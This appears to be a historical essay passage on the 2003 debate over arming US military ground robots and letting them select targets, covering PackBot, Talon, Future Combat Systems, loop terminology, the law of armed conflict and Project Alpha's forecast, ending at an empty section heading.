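# Support Robots or Armed Robots: The 2003 Debate over Whether Military Ground Machines Should Bear and Fire Weapons

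## Support robots, armed robots and autonomy

An unmanned ground vehicle, or ground robot, is a land vehicle with no person aboard. A remote operator or the vehicle's own software steers it. In 2003 the ground robots in US military service were mostly small tracked machines such as PackBot and Talon, which soldiers sent into caves or up to suspected bombs. None carried a gun in combat. Meanwhile, the Army was planning larger vehicles with guns and missiles, and some planners wanted robots that would decide on their own when to fire.

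"The 2003 debate" is a convenient name for the arguments that these plans provoked, which were never organized as a single debate. One part was a study by Project Alpha, a group at the US Joint Forces Command that argued for largely self-directing "tactical autonomous combatants". Others were meetings between Navy engineers and lawyers, Army purchasing plans, and news reports, which repeatedly cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as a standard. Participants often meant different machines by "robot" and different abilities by "autonomous".

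### Weapons and autonomy

People disagree about what counts as a robot. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) require a robot to sense, think and act, which excludes a remote-controlled toy car. Military usage is looser and includes vehicles that a person steers the whole time. The looser sense is more useful for the 2003 debate because so many of the machines involved had little software of their own.

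The Army had wanted ground robots mostly for support work. Engineers experimented with unmanned vehicles for breaching minefields as early as the Second World War. In 2002 a National Research Council committee reviewed the Army's plans in *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. Its chapter *Operational and Technical Requirements* notes only a few references to ground robots in the Army's statement of future capabilities, mostly under intelligence, supply, bomb disposal and mine clearing. Newer plans added some of the infantry's chores, such as carrying packs, bringing up ammunition, recharging batteries and evacuating the wounded. According to the committee, planners had also discussed using robots for lethal missions, which worried some military officials.

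A support robot can become an armed one without much rebuilding. In a December 2005 article in *Small Arms Review*, Robert Bruce described a planned Army vehicle called MULE whose common chassis could serve as a supply carrier, a mine clearer, an ambulance or a weapons platform. A machine's autonomy is separate from whether it is armed, and the table shows how the two combine.

| | Teleoperated: a person steers it | Autonomous: it does the task largely by itself |
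|---|---|---|
| **Unarmed** | PackBot, a scouting and bomb-disposal robot | Donkey, a supply carrier sketched in 2002 |
| **Armed** | SWORDS, a Talon with a gun in place of its gripping arm | Hunter-Killer, an ambush team sketched in 2002 |

*Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) describes PackBot as usually remote-controlled, though it can drive itself back to where it started. SWORDS has less software; its operator drives and shoots over a radio link or a fiber-optic cable. The two machines on the right are hypothetical. The 2002 committee invented them to measure how far the technology had come, and warned readers not to take them as recommendations. Donkey would carry at least 1,000 pounds along a trail of electronic markers, find its own way around rubble and call for a person when it got stuck. The committee classed it as semi-autonomous, so it only loosely fits its column.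 Hunter-Killer was a team of at least ten vehicles, each with up to five small scouts inside. The team would drive to an ambush site, wait there for 30 days if necessary and destroy an enemy force with very little human involvement.

Wingman, another of the committee's inventions, fits none of the four cells. It would drive itself alongside a crewed combat vehicle and pick out enemy targets, but the leader in the crewed vehicle would approve or reject every call for fire. Wingman would therefore have a lot of autonomy in driving but hardly any in firing, and the term "autonomous robot" can refer to either kind of autonomy.

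### Two questions that people often ask as one

The question of whether robots should bear weapons applies even to a machine with no judgment of its own, such as SWORDS, whose operator looks through its cameras, aims and fires. People can object to such a machine because the gun is away from its owner. An enemy may capture the robot or hack into it, and a government may go to war more readily when fewer of its own soldiers are at risk. Lin and colleagues list all of these worries, and none of them depends on software that chooses targets. The main argument in favor, that the soldier operating the gun is out of the line of fire, does not depend on such software either.

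In 1980, decades before SWORDS, the US Army planned to put anti-tank missiles on a remote-controlled all-terrain vehicle. Congress thought the vehicle was too small to take on Soviet armor, and the plan went no further. The military mistook this for an objection to arming robots at all, and according to Singer, the mistake kept weapons off them for almost a decade.

The question "Should robots decide to fire?" is about the choice of target. Critics doubt that software can recognize a lawful target, and ask who is accountable for the death if it makes a mistake. The arguments in favor are that software reacts faster than a person and does not get tired, frightened or vengeful. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that automated targeting could hit military objects more accurately and with less risk to civilians.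 The question also applies to weapons other than robot vehicles, such as a gun fixed to a ship's deck that can choose its own targets.

A person can consistently support arming ground robots and oppose letting weapons fire automatically, or the reverse. Someone may accept a gun on a tracked robot so long as a soldier fires it. In practice, US forces in 2003 were close to the opposite position. Since 1980, their ships had carried guns that could fire automatically, but their ground robots went into combat unarmed.

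Still, the two questions affect each other. A teleoperated vehicle constantly needs a good communication link. The 2002 committee rated that need five out of five, compared with three for an autonomous vehicle working alone. If an enemy jams the link, an armed teleoperated robot becomes useless, so its owner has a reason to let software take over. Autonomy could also save manpower. The committee's small teleoperated robot for searching buildings needed one full-time operator, whereas a single staff officer at a headquarters would control a whole Hunter-Killer team. These incentives are probably the best reason to treat a remote-controlled gun as a step towards a self-directing one, but that is a prediction about what armies will do, and it has little bearing on whether the remote-controlled gun is acceptable in itself.

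Definitions can also conflate autonomy with being armed. The committee held that an Army vehicle counts as autonomous only if it can protect itself in hostile territory; a passer-by should not be able to disable it by throwing a blanket over its sensors. It therefore required such a vehicle to have "adequate lethal or non-lethal weapons for self-defense". Under that definition, an autonomous ground robot is armed, if only with non-lethal weapons, before anyone has debated whether to arm it. The Pentagon later separated the two. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and classifies weapons by who selects the target.

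### One shot, and the three positions of the loop

In the Hunter-Killer ambush, small scout robots detect vehicles coming up a road, then turn on stronger sensors and identify the vehicles as enemy, friendly or civilian. The next step is to decide whether to attack (the committee wanted the team to let a force pass if it was too large to destroy). After a decision to attack, the team fires. A person or machine then assesses whether the vehicles are out of action, whether anybody is surrendering and whether to fire again.

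A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot fire without that person's approval, even if software detects, identifies and aims at the target. A person is *on the loop* if the software carries out all five steps by itself and the weapon fires unless that person, who is supervising, stops it. With people *out of the loop*, the last human decision is to switch the weapon on and send it out.

The main difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" is what happens when the human does nothing. This matters little when the supervisor has ten minutes and a clear picture, but a great deal when the supervisor has two seconds or a broken radio. If the link fails, a robot that needs approval holds its fire, while a supervised robot keeps shooting unless its designers made it stop.

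The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous", "on the loop" to "human-supervised" and "out of the loop" to "full autonomy". The terms match imperfectly, because the 2023 directive counts a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, since it can select and attack targets without further input even if someone is watching. A semi-autonomous weapon also does not always need a person's approval just before it strikes. The category includes a homing missile if a person picked its target before launch. It also includes a weapon that a person sends against a particular formation of tanks, but not one sent to look for tanks in general.

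The position of the loop can depend on how a machine is used as well as on its hardware. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cited Altius, an attack drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself but whose operators, according to its maker's chief executive, still make the final call on each target. The 2002 committee's Hunter-Killer might or might not have needed a person at the base to approve the ambush, depending on the orders in force, with no change to its sensors or guns. The law does not settle the matter either, because the three terms are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out.

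### What the law asks of a shot

Whether a person or a machine decides to fire, the shot must comply with the law of armed conflict, the treaty and customary rules on whom and what a force may attack and how. *Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. If a robot's camera shows a soldier behind a wall and a shopkeeper hiding next door, only the soldier is a lawful target. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A sniper on the roof of an occupied apartment block is a lawful target, and a single rifle shot at him would probably be proportionate, but a missile that would bring down the block almost certainly would not.

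*Rules of engagement* are a commander's orders on when troops may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. A patrol may have orders to hold its fire until someone shoots at it, even if it can see enemy soldiers it could lawfully attack. In a *legal review*, lawyers check whether a new weapon is lawful before forces use it. A robot with a laser designed to blind people permanently would fail, because a 1995 treaty protocol bans such lasers. A machine gun that has already passed review raises few new problems when a soldier fires it by remote control, but many when software picks the targets.

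With a teleoperated weapon, the operator can apply these rules at the moment of firing, to the people in view. With an autonomous weapon, engineers and commanders have to apply them beforehand, when they decide where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what sort of target. A rule such as "Do not fire north of the river" is easy to program, but proportionality is much harder, because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against a military advantage that may have changed by the time the weapon fires.

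### Weapons that already fired by themselves

Machines that fired without a new human decision already existed in 2003. The oldest and simplest are mines, which Bruce called "primitive autonomous weapons". A land mine explodes when it detects pressure. It does not identify what is pressing on it, so a soldier or a child can set it off, and nobody can recall it.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects warships against missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defenses. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it was first deployed in 1980 aboard the USS *Coral Sea*, and it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, firing and kill assessment. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that navies automate such guns because an incoming missile may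 be only seconds away, too close for people to react. The crew can still switch the automatic mode on and off, which puts them on the loop, but they have very little time to intervene.

The US Army's Patriot air-defense missile system needs the crew's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode but engages targets without their input in automatic mode, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The psychologist John Hawley, who had been familiar with Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote for the think tank CNAS (2017) that it was one of the first US weapons with what people now call lethal autonomy.

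During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory attributed the shootdowns to the system mistaking the Tornado for a radar-homing missile and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. They were two of eleven US Patriot engagements. MIT Technology Review reported in June 2005 that US forces had set their 40 batteries to a high degree of automation, which allowed identification errors to become fatal. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004. According to SpaceNews's account of its published summary, the task force found that the system had too much autonomy and that crews should have had more say in choosing targets. Giving crews more say would not have removed the risk entirely, because a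 crew member could still approve a shot at a friendly aircraft that the screen showed as a missile.

These precedents are weak support for an autonomous ground robot. Over open sea, an anti-ship missile shows up on radar against a mostly empty background. Very few harmless things fly fast and straight at a ship, so speed and heading are nearly enough to identify the missile. It has nobody aboard, there are usually no civilians underneath, and the ship may be lost if its defenses wait to fire. The Patriot cases show that the loss of even one of these conditions can be dangerous. Friendly aircraft shared the sky with the missiles, and Patriot batteries shot some of them down.

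Fighters and civilians in a street are the same size, move at the same speed and disappear behind the same walls. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his stock, and a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands is no longer a lawful target. The difference lies in what people are doing and what they intend, neither of which a radar can measure. There is also often more time to decide, which weakens the argument that machines must fire on their own because humans react too slowly. The National Research Council observed in 2002 that even rudimentary unmanned aircraft had taken more than 40 years to develop, and that they worked in a relatively simple environment compared with the ground. Its list of missing capabilities for ground robots included identifying noncombatants and software that could tell a person lying down from any other obstacle.

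## The Pentagon's ground robots around 2003

### PackBot and Talon in the field

Before July 2002, American infantrymen in Afghanistan searched caves by crawling in with a rope tied around the waist and throwing a grappling hook ahead to check for mines and booby traps. CBS News reported in *Readying Robots For War* that this was the best method available when the Pentagon asked iRobot, a small company that had come out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to prepare its PackBot prototypes for the job. Six weeks later the robots were working at a cave complex near the Pakistani border. According to NASA, troops also used them to search buildings and bunkers and to cross live minefields.

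A PackBot weighed 42 pounds and cost $45,000. An operator outside the cave steered it by remote control and watched its video. It could also find a trap by setting it off. CBS News reported in 2002 that the robot was heavy enough to detonate a buried mine and tall enough to catch a tripwire at foot level, though it could detect anything higher only with its cameras. One prototype, Hermes, drove all the way through two tunnels. Soldiers, who no longer had to go in first, then entered to draw maps and work out how much explosive they would need to destroy the cave.

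The robots were clumsy. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Afghanistan, a new robosoldier goes to war* described one called Fester backing up, lurching towards an open doorway and hitting a wooden beam as watching villagers giggled. The radio link was a more serious weakness, and losing contact with an armed robot would be much worse than losing contact with a scouting one. Signals could not get through the walls of deep caves, and the high metal content of some caves made the problem worse. Tom Frost, an iRobot engineer, built a chain of radio repeaters out of parts from old Soviet trucks at Bagram Air Base. Newer robots were supposed to follow their own tracks back if they lost contact.

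Colonel Bruce Jette, who ran the Army's robot deployments, argued for the machines as a way to reduce casualties. He said he had no problem writing to iRobot, "I'm sorry your robot died, can we get another?", and that this letter was much easier to write than one to a parent. He thought robots would be useful in open battle too, but said they would never fully replace soldiers because none of them was as powerful as "the 2.5-pound gray blob inside your head". Neither remark was about weapons. A robot needs no gun and very little intelligence to save the man on the rope, as long as the Army can accept losing it.

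Jette told the Monitor that conventional forces had never before used robots in wartime. Whether that is true depends on the definitions of "robot" and "wartime". American peacekeepers in Bosnia had already driven mine-clearing vehicles by remote control, and in the Second World War German troops used cables to steer small tracked bombs called Goliaths towards tanks and bunkers. PackBot was new mainly in that infantry used it as part of an ordinary search.

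The soldiers wanted a longer neck, so that the camera could look around corners, and a link to the computers in their clothing. Sometimes they preferred an 80-pound robot from Foster-Miller, another Massachusetts company, and in towns they would have liked something small enough to throw through a window. None of the requests CBS News reported was for a gun. However, the prototypes were long enough to carry a grenade launcher and a 12-gauge shotgun, according to Guinness World Records' *First use of military robots in combat*. The Washington Times (2004) described PackBot as still unarmed in April 2004 and suggested that its planned successor could easily carry a simple rocket launcher, and even more easily a mine or an explosive charge.

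Just before the Iraq war, the Army had only a handful of these robots, and the troops gathering in Kuwait were not training with them. Roadside bombs led the Army to use many more. Foster-Miller's 100-pound Talon had first gone to Bosnia in 2000, and by the end of 2004 Talons had carried out roughly 20,000 missions. In a later statement carried by Space Daily, Foster-Miller claimed more than 50,000 bomb-disposal missions, with more than 250 Talons in Iraq and Afghanistan. The number of US ground robots in the two countries rose from about 150 in 2004 to nearly 5,000 by April 2007, according to a news report cited in Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*.

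### What the Pentagon planned and what it fielded

PackBot reached Afghanistan in six weeks, but most of the Pentagon's ground robots took far longer, and many never arrived. In *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense*, McMillan and McPhee (2014), two Army officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, traced the robots' history through the master plans that the Pentagon published from 1991 to 2004. Each plan set out the purpose, schedule and usually the budget of every ground-robot program. The officers compared successive plans, noting where dates had slipped or money had moved, and followed five long-running programs throughout. They could not obtain the plans for 1997 to 1999, and they used no classified material, so their results would not include secret programs.

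The Pentagon had three ground-robot programs in 1991 and 14 in 2004, and it spent about $500 million on them over that period. McMillan and McPhee called this a rounding error in federal terms. They counted three kinds of system fielded with that money: a bomb-disposal robot, an Air Force vehicle for clearing unexploded ordnance, and equipment that let soldiers drive mine-clearing vehicles from a safe distance. All three were essentially remote-controlled. Some robots could retrace their path to their starting point, but no fielded system was more autonomous than that.

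The Tactical Unmanned Ground Vehicle, a robot scout meant to find targets for other weapons, was the program with the highest priority in the early years. In 1991 the Pentagon expected to start producing it in 1997, but by 2004 the program had changed its name several times and still had no vehicle in regular service. Officials had acknowledged the difficulty in the 1991 plan, writing that teleoperation was feasible but autonomous operation was not.

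Even programs that soldiers wanted ran late. The remote-controlled mine-clearing vehicles worked well in Bosnia and received more funding as a result, but the date for approving full production slipped from 1998 in the 1996 plan to 2001 in the 2000 plan and late 2005 in the 2003 plan. Troops in Iraq did not ask for these vehicles, although they faced roadside bombs every day. McMillan and McPhee guessed that many of the troops had never heard of the equipment, or had become so good at clearing roads without it that they did not look for anything better.

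McMillan and McPhee also tried to measure whether developers or soldiers were driving this work. Developers "push" a technology when they build it in the hope that soldiers will want it, and soldiers "pull" a technology when they demand it for a job they already have. The two officers divided 1991 to 2004 into three eras of conflict, labeled each program as mainly push or mainly pull in each era, and added up the money. They classed 57 percent of it as push and 43 percent as pull. These figures are less precise than they look, because the officers assigned the labels themselves, largely according to whether a system had reached the troops. A robot that soldiers badly wanted but engineers could not build would therefore have counted as push. The split is decent evidence that much of the money went into machines that troops never received, but weaker evidence of what soldiers wanted.

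McMillan and McPhee sorted the programs into six military functions, such as maneuver, intelligence and sustainment, according to their main intended use. Force protection, which means keeping one's own troops safe, had the most, with 14 programs and systems from the whole period. (The 2004 plan also had 14 programs, but this is a coincidence.) Force protection included bomb disposal, mine clearing and guard duty. McMillan and McPhee worried that this made the collection lopsided and recommended more robots for other functions. But bomb-disposal teams and engineers were also the users who most clearly wanted robots, because their work is slow and extremely dangerous, and can often be done within range of a cable or a short radio link.

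The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq strengthened this pattern. Congress added $24 million in fiscal 2003 for robots that were ready to use and another $12 million the following year, and the 2004 plan reported 162 new machines on their way to the troops. When the Army urgently needed a mine-clearing robot, it gave up on its own development schedule and bought a Croatian machine already on the market. It bought PackBot and Talon in much the same way. Officials asked for proposals in May 2002, signed contracts with both manufacturers in October, and had seven Talons and two PackBots by February 2003. These quick purchases were of existing, remote-controlled support robots.

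### Weapons enter the plans

The idea of arming ground robots predated 2003. In the 1991 plan, the Pentagon listed "target engagement" among the possible uses of ground robots, along with logistics and runway repair. The idea produced few results over the next ten years, and the robot scout was meant to find targets for others to shoot.

That changed with the 2001 plan, which turned the remains of the scout program into Gladiator, a teleoperated or semi-autonomous vehicle for the Marine Corps. The Marines wanted it to scout, breach obstacles, lay smoke, relay radio messages, counter snipers and fire directly at an enemy. By 2004 it weighed 1,600 pounds and had a choice of four payloads: a charge for blasting through obstacles, a chemical detector, a smoke launcher, and a weapons module for anything from crowd control to lethal fire. Two Marine battalions had tried it out and worked on tactics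 for it. McMillan and McPhee noted that Marines on foot could not drag a broken-down Gladiator off the battlefield.

Programs for guarding bases also began to include weapons. The Air Force's REDCAR first appeared in the 2003 plan, with one robot to watch, another to engage intruders and a small one for tight spaces. A year later the Air Force described the second robot as a vehicle that would travel at up to 40 miles per hour and carry a lethal weapon. REDCAR was to work with MDARS, a robot that had been patrolling warehouses and depots largely by itself. Plans for future MDARS models now also included lethal and non-lethal responses. McMillan and McPhee doubted that commanders would let an armed robot that could drive itself decide when to shoot, and expected people to keep control of its weapons for many years.

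The 2004 plan added the Armed Robotic Technology objective to the list. This Army research effort was meant to give the planned Armed Robotic Vehicle "advanced autonomous capabilities", a phrase that could cover driving, firing or both. The Army hoped to show a prototype working under realistic conditions by 2008, but the plan gave no budget and no date for putting the technology into service.

By 2004, the Pentagon had several armed ground robots in planning or testing, and experience from thousands of missions with unarmed ones. That experience only partly applied to armed robots, because disarming bombs with a Talon teaches an operator a good deal about steering a robot through a camera but hardly anything about using one to tell a gunman from a bystander. The Army did try the quicker approach of mounting a gun on an existing robot, the Talon, and called the result SWORDS. Most of the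 planned armed robots, however, were much bigger vehicles that did not yet exist.

### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

Part of the pressure for bigger robots came from Congress. In section 220 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, *Public Law 106–398*, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their "operational ground combat vehicles" unmanned by 2015. The deadline for a matching goal for aircraft that strike deep in enemy territory was 2010. Accounts of the ground goal sometimes give the wrong year. Congress passed the act in 2000 and asked for an update on the goal in a later act, for fiscal 2006.

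Section 220's goal of making one-third of vehicles unmanned applied only to combat vehicles that the Army bought through one program, Future Combat Systems. If the Army bought 900 such vehicles, 300 of them would have to be unmanned. The thousands of tanks and troop carriers it already owned did not count. *Robots Go to War*, in Popular Science, described the goal more broadly, as covering a third of all operational ground vehicles.

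Congress did not require the vehicles to be autonomous. In Section 220, it called for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" and defined the machines as autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, so long as forces could deploy, retask, recover and reuse them. Teleoperated vehicles alone could have met the goal in full. Congress did not specify who should fire a robot's weapons or require the robots to have any, and it left unclear whether an unarmed supply carrier would count as a combat vehicle. The text supports the view that Congress wanted fewer people inside the vehicles. It does not support the stronger claim, which people sometimes make by citing the goal, that Congress wanted robots to do the fighting.

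There is a sensible engineering case for removing a tank's crew. The Washington Times pointed out that much of a tank's size, weight and cost goes into keeping its crew alive. Its armor has to enclose enough space for a commander, a gunner, a loader and a driver. Without them, the vehicle can be smaller and cheaper, and its owner can risk it more freely.

Congress supported the goal by reserving $100 million of the research agency DARPA's budget for demonstrations of unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. It also ordered the Pentagon to report by the end of January 2001 on how each service would proceed. The Army had to explain how it would move from its existing strategy for Future Combat Systems to one that could meet the one-third goal, which suggests that legislators thought the existing strategy would fall short.

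### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the Army's plan to replace its heavy armored forces with lighter vehicles that it could fly to a war quickly. The new crewed vehicles were to weigh less than 20 tons, so they could not carry the armor of a main battle tank. They were supposed to survive by using sensors and a mobile data network to locate the enemy and fire first. Robots suited this idea well because they could drive ahead and find the enemy before the crewed vehicles came within range.

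After an Army science conference, Scientific American's *Future Combat, Part 1* described support jobs for the robots: scouting for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, exploring caves and bunkers, evacuating the wounded and ferrying supplies. The Army's plans also included an armed robot. In 2003, Roxana Tiron's *Lack of autonomy hampering progress of battlefield robots* described the three ground robots for which the Army had just asked companies for proposals.

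| Robot | Planned weight | Planned work | Planned weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle | Under 30 pounds | Scouting streets, buildings and sewers; detecting chemical and biological agents | None |
| MULE | About 2.5 tons | Carrying 2,000 pounds of equipment for infantry; clearing mines | Only in a weapons version |
| Armed Robotic Vehicle | 5 to 6 tons | Scouting and fighting | Machine gun, automatic cannon and missiles |

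The small robot was a lighter version of the PackBot, and Major General Joseph Yakovac, who ran the Army's ground combat vehicle programs, called it the easy one. The Armed Robotic Vehicle had no such predecessor in the field. It would have weighed more than a hundred times as much as a PackBot and carried weapons that could destroy other vehicles.

Yakovac told Tiron that ground robots would get $500 million of the program's budget of about $13.7 billion for 2004 to 2009. He considered that a hefty sum, and it was about as much as the Pentagon's ground-robot programs had spent in the 14 years that McMillan and McPhee studied. The Army meant to spend it in five. But it was less than 4 percent of the budget, and robots were supposed to make up a third of the program's vehicles. The two shares need not match, because a robot may be cheaper than a crewed vehicle and can use technology that other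 parts of the program pay for. Even so, the allocation looks small, because the robots needed the most new technology.

Each robot would have two years of development and then a one-year second phase, and the first versions might be finished by 2007. Yakovac admitted that the schedule was ambitious. He also said that the Army had not thought through how robots would affect supply, training and the way soldiers worked with machines. The Army had asked for bids on a six-ton robot with missiles before explaining how troops would fight alongside it.

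According to Popular Science, the robots would do some tasks entirely by themselves but fire weapons only while a soldier was operating them. The official position was that a person would always be in the loop before a robot used lethal force. The Armed Robotic Vehicle was thus close to Wingman, the National Research Council's hypothetical vehicle. It was a far more cautious design than the self-directing combat robots that planners at Joint Forces Command were forecasting at the time.

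Some observers did not expect the caution to last. John Pike, who directed the military-policy group GlobalSecurity.org, told Popular Science that autonomous lethal robots made so much sense that they were inevitable. He thought they would arrive gradually, as robots took on more of the carrying, then more of the watching, and finally the fighting. He pointed out that armies have to train soldiers out of a reluctance to kill that robots don't have. Peter Danielson, an ethicist at the University of British Columbia, expected more public scrutiny than Pike did, but saw a similar pressure, because the wish to protect one's own troops pushes them farther and farther from the enemy.

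Danielson's point is better supported than Pike's. Armies do want to move their people out of danger, as PackBot shows, but that requires only a longer communication link. Pike also had to assume that armies would find the soldier at the other end of the link unnecessary or too slow. That might happen, but there is little evidence for it up to 2005. After years of experience with robots that carried and watched, the Pentagon still planned to have a soldier fire the weapons.

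### How well could the robots drive?

The plan left firing to soldiers but depended on robots that could drive themselves. One experiment in the Pentagon's plans aimed at a vehicle whose two-person crew could control up to ten unmanned systems, which is possible only if the systems need very little attention.

Driving cross-country is hard for a machine because it has to work out which ground it can safely cross. The robots of the time typically did this in four steps. Laser scanners and cameras measured the surroundings to build a three-dimensional model. Software searched the model for obstacles and marked them on a flat map, with safe ground in one color and forbidden ground in another. Satellite navigation and instruments tracking the robot's speed and turns located it on the map. Finally, the software compared possible routes and picked one, following rules such as staying on the road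 if possible and avoiding steep slopes.

The first two steps caused most of the trouble. A bush and a boulder can have the same outline, but a vehicle can drive through only the bush. A ditch is worse, because from a distance it may look like a harmless dip. Sensor range was also limited. Popular Science reported that good sensors gave a reasonably clear view for 50 to 100 yards, a distance that a vehicle moving at 35 miles per hour covers in three to six seconds. Better sensors do not automatically solve this, because they produce more data, and the robot may have to slow down while its computers process it.

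The magazine's reporter watched an Army test vehicle, XUV 12, deal with these problems in the woods of Pennsylvania. The robot, which ran on nearly a million lines of code, left its trail because the software had found a more direct route, then braked because that route led through trees. It backed up, scanned the scene again, turned hard left and squeezed between two trunks. At the edge of the trail it stopped again before a steep, slippery bank, then climbed it. The engineers were delighted, with good reason given the state of the technology, but a five-ton vehicle that stops in front of a bank is an easy target in combat.

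Scott Myers, president of General Dynamics Robotic Systems, which built XUV 12, was much more optimistic. He said that his company's vehicles could already do 60 percent of what human scouts did and would manage 90 percent by 2010. He thought the remaining obstacle was money, not technology. McMillan and McPhee drew a different conclusion from the master plans. They agreed that unstable budgets had delayed nearly every program. But the robot scout had failed to reach the troops even when it was the best-funded program, which they attributed to the difficulty of making complex decisions in unpredictable surroundings. Their view is better supported. Myers was selling robots, and a percentage of a scout's job means little unless we know which tasks it leaves out. A robot that can watch a road all night but cannot tell whether the men on it are armed may be able to fill most of a scout's hours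 and still lack the most important skill.

DARPA held a more public test in March 2004. The first Grand Challenge was a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert, with $1 million for the first to finish within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles qualified. About half failed within the first half mile, and the best covered only about seven miles. TerraMax, a six-wheeled Marine Corps truck automated by the Oshkosh Truck Corporation, stopped after one mile because of a software fault. The race took place about a year after the Army had asked for bids on robots it hoped to finish by 2007.

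DARPA held the second race in October 2005 over a course of about 132 miles and doubled the prize to $2 million. Five vehicles finished, including TerraMax. The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford University team had fitted with five laser sensors and a camera. It averaged 19 miles per hour and reached a top speed of 38. Sebastian Thrun, the team's leader, thought a version of it could be ready for military convoys almost immediately.

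Going from seven miles to 132 in 19 months was remarkable progress, and it weakens any conclusion from the first race that driverless vehicles were hopeless. Stanley's drive was roughly what the National Research Council had imagined for Donkey, its supply carrier. But the race tested only driving. Stanley's greatest difficulty was a flock of birds on a dry lakebed, which confused its sensors until the birds moved. No one on the course was hiding, surrendering or shooting at the vehicles, so a vehicle could win without being able to identify noncombatants, one of the abilities the council had found missing.

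Donald Verhoff, Oshkosh's head of technology, said a robot truck should stop for a child but run over a man with a grenade launcher. Trucks could not yet do this. The truck would have to recognize a weapon and judge whether the person holding it was an enemy, without ever making a mistake, and so even an unarmed truck would be deciding to kill. Popular Science expected the military to use self-driving vehicles first in supply convoys, and put a robot tank that could choose its own targets decades away. On the evidence of 2005, that order was right. Support robots needed only the ability that had just improved so much, while a robot that decided when to fire needed others that nobody had demonstrated.

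### Two cancellations

The Army never fielded the armed robot of Future Combat Systems. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the program's crewed vehicles, and the Army ended the whole program a few months later. McMillan and McPhee blamed rising costs and missed deadlines. Gates also objected to the program's central idea that vehicles could rely on information to make up for thin armor. He argued that it did not reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan, where attackers often buried bombs in the road. The decision was therefore mostly about crewed vehicles and money, and it did not settle whether robots should carry weapons.

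It did remove the basis for the one-third goal, because Congress had defined the goal in terms of vehicles bought through Future Combat Systems. Officials still treated the goal as a target for the whole Army. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, said the service would fall well short of it, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. She added that the Army had found ground robots useful for particular missions, such as neutralizing roadside bombs.

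The Army tried again with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which was meant to drive ahead of crewed vehicles and carry weapons under a soldier's control. The Army had built only prototypes when it stopped the program in 2025, during a wider overhaul of its purchases. Its leaders argued that an expensive robot made little sense if a cheap drone could destroy it. Jette had argued for PackBot on the grounds that the Army could accept losing one.

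## Project Alpha's 2003 case for robots that fight

In the summer of 2003, a small group at the US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters responsible for getting the armed services to work together, extended Jette's argument for expendable robots to robots that fight.

### A small group and a big forecast

U.S. Joint Forces Command set up Project Alpha in Suffolk, Virginia, in early 2002. According to the command's fact sheet from that year, *Project Alpha*, the group's job was to "scout the future" for ideas that could change the military. Teams of three or four people spent three to four months on an idea, then sent a report to officials who might take it further. The group bought nothing and ran no programs. One of its first four reports proposed swarms of small, cheap unmanned vehicles under a single supervisor, with humans "on the loop".

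The robot study had a bolder title, "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human out of the Loop". Gordon Johnson led the team, and Russ Richards directed Project Alpha. From July 29 to August 1, 2003, the command sponsored a workshop at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore to outline how forces might use autonomous machines. It announced the study's forecast on August 4 in a press release, U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Military Robots of the Future* (2003). "By as early as 2025", autonomous robots on the battlefield "might not be the exception, but, in fact, the norm". (By 2025 armed ground robots were fighting in Ukraine, though mostly under remote control.)

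*Robots on the Battlefield* (2003), a Robotic Nation blog post from that week, gave both 2005 and 2025 as the date. The 2005 error probably came from the command's own website, because JoeSox's *It's official*, a post on a programmers' forum, quoted the same sentence with 2005 in it and linked to the command's page. Another forum member, who had just watched Japanese robots waddle around an indoor soccer pitch, thought 2005 was absurd and even 2025 was early for an AI fit to kill people.

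The press was already imagining robot armies. In April 2003 The New York Times Magazine ran a long article about an unmanned combat aircraft. An excerpt in The Kurzweil Library's *The Unmanned Army* (2003) describes a future in which no American in uniform would fight on a battlefield and "divisions of unmanned ground vehicles" would race towards enemy capitals. Defense Tech's *The Times Goes Gooey Over Drones* (2003) replied that all its sources expected robots to fight beside soldiers, not replace them. After the August announcement, Gizmodo's *Robot armies by the year 2025?* joked about the timing, a few weeks after the release of *Terminator 3*, and described Project Alpha as the office responsible for working out how to build such armies. The group's aim was more bureaucratic. Johnson complained that the Navy, Air Force and Army each had robot programs but nobody at the Pentagon had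 an overall plan, and he wanted an office there to coordinate them.

The full study, report 03-10, does not seem to be public. A reference librarian at the U.S. Naval War College could not find a copy in 2014, after the command had closed. Johnson and Richards may therefore have had better evidence than they gave in the press release and in interviews.

### What Johnson meant by a "combatant"

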